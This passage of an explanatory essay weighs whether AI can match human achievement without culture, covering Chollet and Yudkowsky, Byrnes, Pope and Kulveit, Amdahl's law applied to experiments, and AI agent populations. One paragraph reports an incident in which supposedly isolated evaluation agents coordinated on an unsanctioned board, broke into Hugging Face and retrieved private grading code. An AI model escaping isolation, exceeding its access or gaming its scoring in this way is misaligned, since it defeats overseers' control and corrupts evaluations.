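The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The first is broadly right about humanity's collective achievements, although tests of gifted children and the wheel experiments leave a large role for individual ability. Most of the dispute concerns the other three. Having a body matters here only as a source of knowledge, since AI systems without bodies have already made discoveries in mathematics.

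### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2017 François Chollet, who later designed the first ARC test, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI would improve its own design, the improved AI would do the same, and soon AI would be far more intelligent than people. Chollet objected that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and an environment, so improving the brain alone cannot increase it without limit. He suggested, for example, that a human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days.

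Chollet thinks most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. Since no individual could build an AI, and it has taken billions of people thousands of years to get close, he concludes that a single AI could not build a better one either. He also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that children need other people to develop normally, but argues that nearly every child in human history has had other people around, so natural selection did not favor an ability to develop without them. Similarly, the visual part of the brain needs light in childhood, but the light does not contain the instructions for seeing.

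Yudkowsky answers the point about high IQs with an argument from genetics. If a new mental ability required ten genes, and half the population had each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities must therefore be almost universal, and Einstein's brain had the same basic machinery as everyone else's. If so, the range of human ability shows little about what a differently built mind could do.

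Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument would not prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees, which also depend on a body and an environment. *Limits to Learning* attributes the difference between the two species to imitation and denies that humans are individually much cleverer. If that is right, the comparison is not evidence of what greater intelligence can do. But even then, a modest change in how individuals learn eventually enabled humans to reach the Moon, so a modest change in how machines learn could also have large effects.

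AlphaGo Zero is a better counterexample to Chollet, because in three days it surpassed what people had learned about Go over centuries. It refutes the general rule that no single system can get further than a civilisation that has worked hard on the same problem, but the rule may still hold for problems without a perfect simulator.

### Having a culture's products and taking part in it

Bakshi uses the law to illustrate the difference between having a culture's products and taking part in the culture. A model trained on court judgments has never settled a dispute or written an opinion that later courts cited. Bakshi thinks this difference may matter for general intelligence, but admits that it is harder to show that general intelligence requires taking part than that it requires the products.

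Bakshi counts something as a requirement for general intelligence only if a system without it would fail across a substantial range of tasks. Mathematics does not seem to be such a range, since AI systems have used earlier results and produced new ones that others have built on. The case for a requirement is stronger in work that depends on unpublished know-how, such as judging which draft an organisation's readers will find useful.

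Part of the obstacle is that released models learn nothing from their conversations with users, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out. Unlike a judge, who in her twentieth year on the bench can draw on the previous nineteen, a model does not benefit from its earlier conversations unless somebody saves notes from them or uses them in later training.

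*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written notes will become quite useful for this purpose over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using them. But irrelevant notes can distract a model. In the essay's example, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while another model, Kimi K2.5, always mentioned it.

A different reply is that machines may not need culture for the reasons people do. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to three limits. A lifetime contains less than a million hours of experience, each person has one brain with a fixed amount of computing power, and people cannot copy what is in one brain into another. Language, teaching and institutions are ways around these limits.

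The Rubik's cube illustrates the second limit. Researchers have used computers to show that it can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but a table of the shortest solutions would be gigantic. The fastest people use methods that take about 50 moves and fit in a short booklet. Griffiths regards breaking a problem into stages, which can seem like part of intelligence itself, as a way to reduce computation, so a machine with more computing power might not need it.

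The third limit matters most for tacit knowledge. John Wentworth has pointed out that a copy of an AI keeps the tacit knowledge of the original. When a master violin maker dies, the apprentices have only what they picked up. A company can copy a trained robot controller onto a thousand robots, and each will have the same skill even though nobody can describe it in words.

In terms of Henrich's model, exact copying removes the typical learner's shortfall, so a single copy is enough to preserve a skill. But it also removes the variation between learners that produces improvements, so improvement has to come from giving the copies different experiences and then combining what they learn. Developers can do this during training, as with AlphaGo Zero, whose games all improved one network. They do not yet have an equally reliable way to do it for models already in use in thousands of offices.

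Copying therefore weakens the second premise but does not refute it, because a machine still has to acquire a tacit skill once, probably through practice, before anyone can copy it.

### Whether data from reality sets the limit

*Limits to Learning* supports the third premise with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a language model's errors to its size and the amount of text it learned from. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated one such law in 2022:

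error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training text, and the error measures how badly it predicts the next token. With 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion tokens, the error is about 1.94. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would have an error of 1.85, and a model of the original size trained on ten times as much text would have an error of 1.86. Other researchers have since revised the constants, but the pattern of diminishing returns is well established.

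The essay treats model size as thinking and training text as observation. On that reading, more thinking soon stops helping unless there is more to observe. The essay also offers readers a choice between an IQ of 200 and every research paper of the next fifty years. Most people would probably take the papers, but this would not show that observations are worth more than thought, because the papers would also contain fifty years of other people's thinking.

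The scaling law also describes one kind of learner, and a different kind may get more from the same data. In an example adapted from Yudkowsky's reply, a sequence of coin flips keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. A learner that only counts will conclude after 300 flips that heads come up a third of the time. It will always bet on tails and be wrong on every third flip, however many flips it sees. A learner that notices the pattern after a dozen flips will make no more mistakes.

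Thought cannot replace an observation that the existing data do not imply. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its result. The experiment shows that light and matter behave like waves. However, Louis de Broglie predicted in 1924 that electrons would behave like waves, and experiments confirmed it three years later. His prediction still depended on earlier measurements of light and atoms.

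The premise is therefore false for mathematics, where a proof needs no new data from the world, and partly true for experimental science. As MIRI points out in its reply to the general argument, a learner needs some experience of any new problem, but it does not follow that the learner needs much, or that collecting it takes thirty years rather than three days.

### Byrnes's simple learning algorithm

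Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has a much higher opinion of human learners. In 2025 he argued that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that explains most of human intelligence. The cortex repeats a similar six-layered unit about a hundred million times. With little change to this brain design, people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed. People already had the ability to make the discoveries that culture accumulated.

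If Byrnes is right, an AI with a similar algorithm could work out new subjects for itself, as people do. Byrnes expects that it could learn to an adult's level on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that turning the first impressive version into a superhuman one would take zero to thirty person-years of research.

The hardware estimate is doubtful. One reader objected that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. If each needed one byte of memory, they would fill about 3,000 32-gigabyte graphics cards. Byrnes could reply that many connections are redundant, but we can't tell how many because we don't know how the algorithm works.

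Byrnes contrasts this algorithm with language models, which get most of their power from imitating human text. In 2025 Byrnes expected this to limit them to existing human knowledge, thought it unclear how to make them much better beyond that point, and predicted that they would remain research tools comparable to a search engine. Byrnes's example of how long a problem can stay unsolved was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved in November 2026.

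In July 2026 AI also settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reports that the proof-checking software Lean had already checked the proof by the time a Lean specialist woke up. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after its users told it not to give up. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any one line is removed, some set of loops runs along every line exactly twice.

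Language models have thus gone beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics, so the expected ceiling was wrong at least there. Byrnes had explicitly included models trained on problems with checkable answers, so that training can't excuse the failed prediction. In June 2026 Byrnes restated the view by comparing language models to chess programs, which keep improving but will never take over the world. Language models, on this view, may likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more.

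This version is harder to refute. Byrnes had proposed testing whether an AI could found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. That is much closer to the open-ended work at which Epoch AI found models weak. The mathematical results do not show that language models could pass this test.

Byrnes's main reason for doubt is that copying what learners have written does not teach a system to keep learning as they did. In a discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes accepts that engineers might build a system that keeps collecting data and retraining a language model on it. The continued learning would then come from the retraining program, not from imitation. That distinction fairly describes how such a system works, but it makes little difference to whether AI can match people.

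*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a practical objection to waiting for a different kind of AI. It argues that companies don't need another design for now, because language models still improve with more computing power. If someone did invent a better design, the computing power to run it at the scale of a human brain would already exist.

### Pope, Kulveit and the jump in human capability

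The human brain evolved over millions of years, but most technology appeared within the last ten thousand years. Some writers on AI risk expect AI capabilities to jump in a similar way. Quintin Pope argues that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks.

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. On this account, human capability grew rapidly once people could pass on more of what they had learned.

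Pope says AI training already keeps what it learns, because developers put most of their computing power into one long process and save the result. Developers therefore have no hidden advantage of that size left to discover. Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast if it took over AI research or began collecting its own data, but does not think the human example is a reason to expect this.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that animals already had many ways to pass on what they learned, including teaching, imitation and lasting changes to the environment such as beaver dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the animal does something and when it sees another do it. If a channel for imitation already existed, it would be odd for evolution to have left such a large benefit unused. Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may instead have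 been the start of cultural evolution, a new search process that ran in many brains at once. Such a process could begin suddenly, and nobody knows enough about its cause to rule out something similar in AI.

Mirror neurons are weaker evidence than they seem, because monkeys have them but seldom imitate. Apes also rarely copied solutions they were shown in Herrmann and colleagues' tests. But Kulveit's main point does not depend on mirror neurons. Pope's conclusion requires knowing why human capability jumped, and several explanations fit the same history.

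Kulveit also doubts that AI has already made the gain Pope describes. If a user explained something new to GPT-4, the model did not retain it in the next conversation. A language model keeps what it learns in training but loses most of what it works out in use, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If developers found a reliable way to preserve and combine what models learn in use, the improvement might resemble the one that culture gave people. Pope's explanation of the human jump would then be a reason to expect a jump in AI.

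### How much slow experiments hold back progress

Even a machine that reasons far better than any person has to wait for a drug trial to finish. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much faster a program will run on more processors, gives the size of this effect. If a share s of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes k times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

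However large k becomes, the total can never exceed 1/s. If s is 0.4, for example, the limit is 2.5.

| Share of work that better thinking cannot speed up | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |

A comment under George3d6's second essay, *Against intelligence*, gives the maximum speed-up as 1/(1 − x), where x is the share of the work that better thinking cannot speed up. The correct formula is 1/x. If 90% of the work were slow experiments, the maximum speed-up would be about 1.1 times, not the tenfold given by the comment's formula.

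Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, shows how large s can be. Using AI, Insilico Medicine chose the drug's target protein and designed the molecule in about 18 months. The first volunteers received it in November 2021. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, received it on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

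Suppose finding the molecule takes four years without AI and everything afterwards takes nine. Then s is 9/13, or 0.69. Cutting the four years to one and a half makes the whole process 1.24 times faster, and an AI that designed the drug instantly would make it only 1.44 times faster.

But biology fixes only part of those nine years. Trials of drugs for this disease typically follow each patient for about a year, because it takes that long to see whether the lungs are still getting worse. Much of the remaining time goes on raising money, recruiting patients, analysing results and waiting for decisions. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Companies and governments saved years by overlapping stages that normally follow one another and by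 paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. A method of choosing drugs that doubled the success rate would halve the number of trials per approved drug, though each trial would take as long as before. An accurate enough simulation can answer some questions without a trial, but no such simulation exists for most diseases.

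Yudkowsky's guesses about AI research show why s is hard to estimate. Yudkowsky guessed that if researchers could think a thousand times faster but had no faster computers, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. By the formula, that makes s about 0.02, so thinking would take up 98% of the work. Yudkowsky also guessed that computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress by at most five times, so computing could take up as much as 80% of the work. The two shares cannot both be so large if the work always divides in the same way, but they could be if researchers adapt, for example by running smaller experiments when thinking is faster and larger ones when computing is faster.

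The formula therefore limits what faster thinking can achieve if people keep running the same experiments. The limit is weaker for a cleverer researcher, because choosing a different experiment is part of the thinking.

### Whether AI agents can form a collective brain

If human achievement is the work of populations, a population of AI agents might be a fairer comparison than a single model. *Limits to Learning* predicts that it would be much easier for a group of agents to develop its own culture than for one agent to get far ahead alone, because agents are easy to duplicate.

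Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that groups of agents could ease a shortage of data. A lone agent that learns from its own actions tends to settle into a routine and stop encountering anything new. A model trained carelessly on its own writing loses rare cases and becomes more uniform. Other agents can prevent this by constantly changing the situations each agent faces. As one agent improves, its rivals face harder problems, much as gazelles evolve to run faster when cheetahs do.

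In 2024, however, they reported that systems of many agents still failed at what they call compounding innovation, in which each advance creates the opportunity for the next. Rivalry in two-player games eventually produces a few strategies that beat one another in a cycle. Imitation can also stop innovation if agents lose a lot by trying new things and lose little by copying, because then they all copy and none has anything new to offer.

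Events in 2026 suggest that agents have become much better at sharing what they find. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code.

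The agents passed on techniques and improved on one another's work, which is the basic mechanism of cumulative culture, and they did so without people organising it. But this lasted only a short time and served a narrow goal, and there was no comparison group of isolated agents, so it is unclear how much the sharing helped. Nobody has yet shown that a population of agents can keep making important discoveries over many rounds without new ideas from people.

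Of Henrich and Muthukrishna's four conditions for a productive collective brain, AI populations seem weakest on the fourth, which is that members think differently. They can be very large and well connected, and can pass on files without error. Suppose ten researchers each have an independent 20% chance of seeing how to solve a problem. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 89%. If ten copies of a model each have the same 20% chance but all think alike, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only 20%. Varying the instructions, adding some randomness and using models from rival companies all help, but it is unclear how much.

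A larger group does not always outthink a single person, either. Yudkowsky cites a 1999 game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong young players. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that speech is a poor way to combine brains, and expects machines that exchange information faster to combine their abilities with less loss. The game is weak evidence, because Kasparov was a much better player than almost anyone on the other side and could read their public discussion. Still, it is a reason not to assume that billions of people together have anything close to billions of times one person's thinking power.

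### How the argument can reverse

A low estimate of individual intelligence can support the conclusion that AI will achieve more than people fear or hope, as well as the more common conclusion that it will achieve less. *Limits to Learning*, which credits imitation for the human lead over chimpanzees, suggests that a cat's brain could probably be as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could set its connections directly. If so, the habit of absorbing what others already knew made humans special, and language models do that on a larger scale than any person.

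The same account attributes new discoveries to recombining ideas and testing many attempts, most of which fail. Machines can do this too, as AlphaEvolve showed by searching through programs. If Einstein's brain "just happened" to be where certain ideas first combined, a machine that holds more ideas and tries more combinations should not need a special gift to do similar work.

Someone could resist this conclusion by rating individual people more highly. Perhaps they choose among combinations with an insight that copying and search do not provide. But this weakens the first premise of the inference, because more of human achievement would come from individual minds and less from the long history that machines lack. Byrnes takes this view and expects more from AI as a result, since any learning algorithm that runs in a brain could presumably run in a computer.

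The reversed argument is weak where it assumes that a low estimate of human intelligence makes humans easier to match at every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that excellent results on one kind of task do not justify assumptions about others. A machine might need little to equal a mathematician, whose attempts it can check in seconds, and much more to equal a nurse or a farmer.

Fast copying and searching also help only if there is a quick way to tell which attempts worked. Suppose a machine had no records to learn from and had to discover how to make bitter cassava safe, judging each recipe only by the health of the people who ate it. It would have to wait years for nerve damage to appear, just as a family would. It could avoid the wait if it knew enough chemistry to suspect cyanide and measure how much was left in the food.
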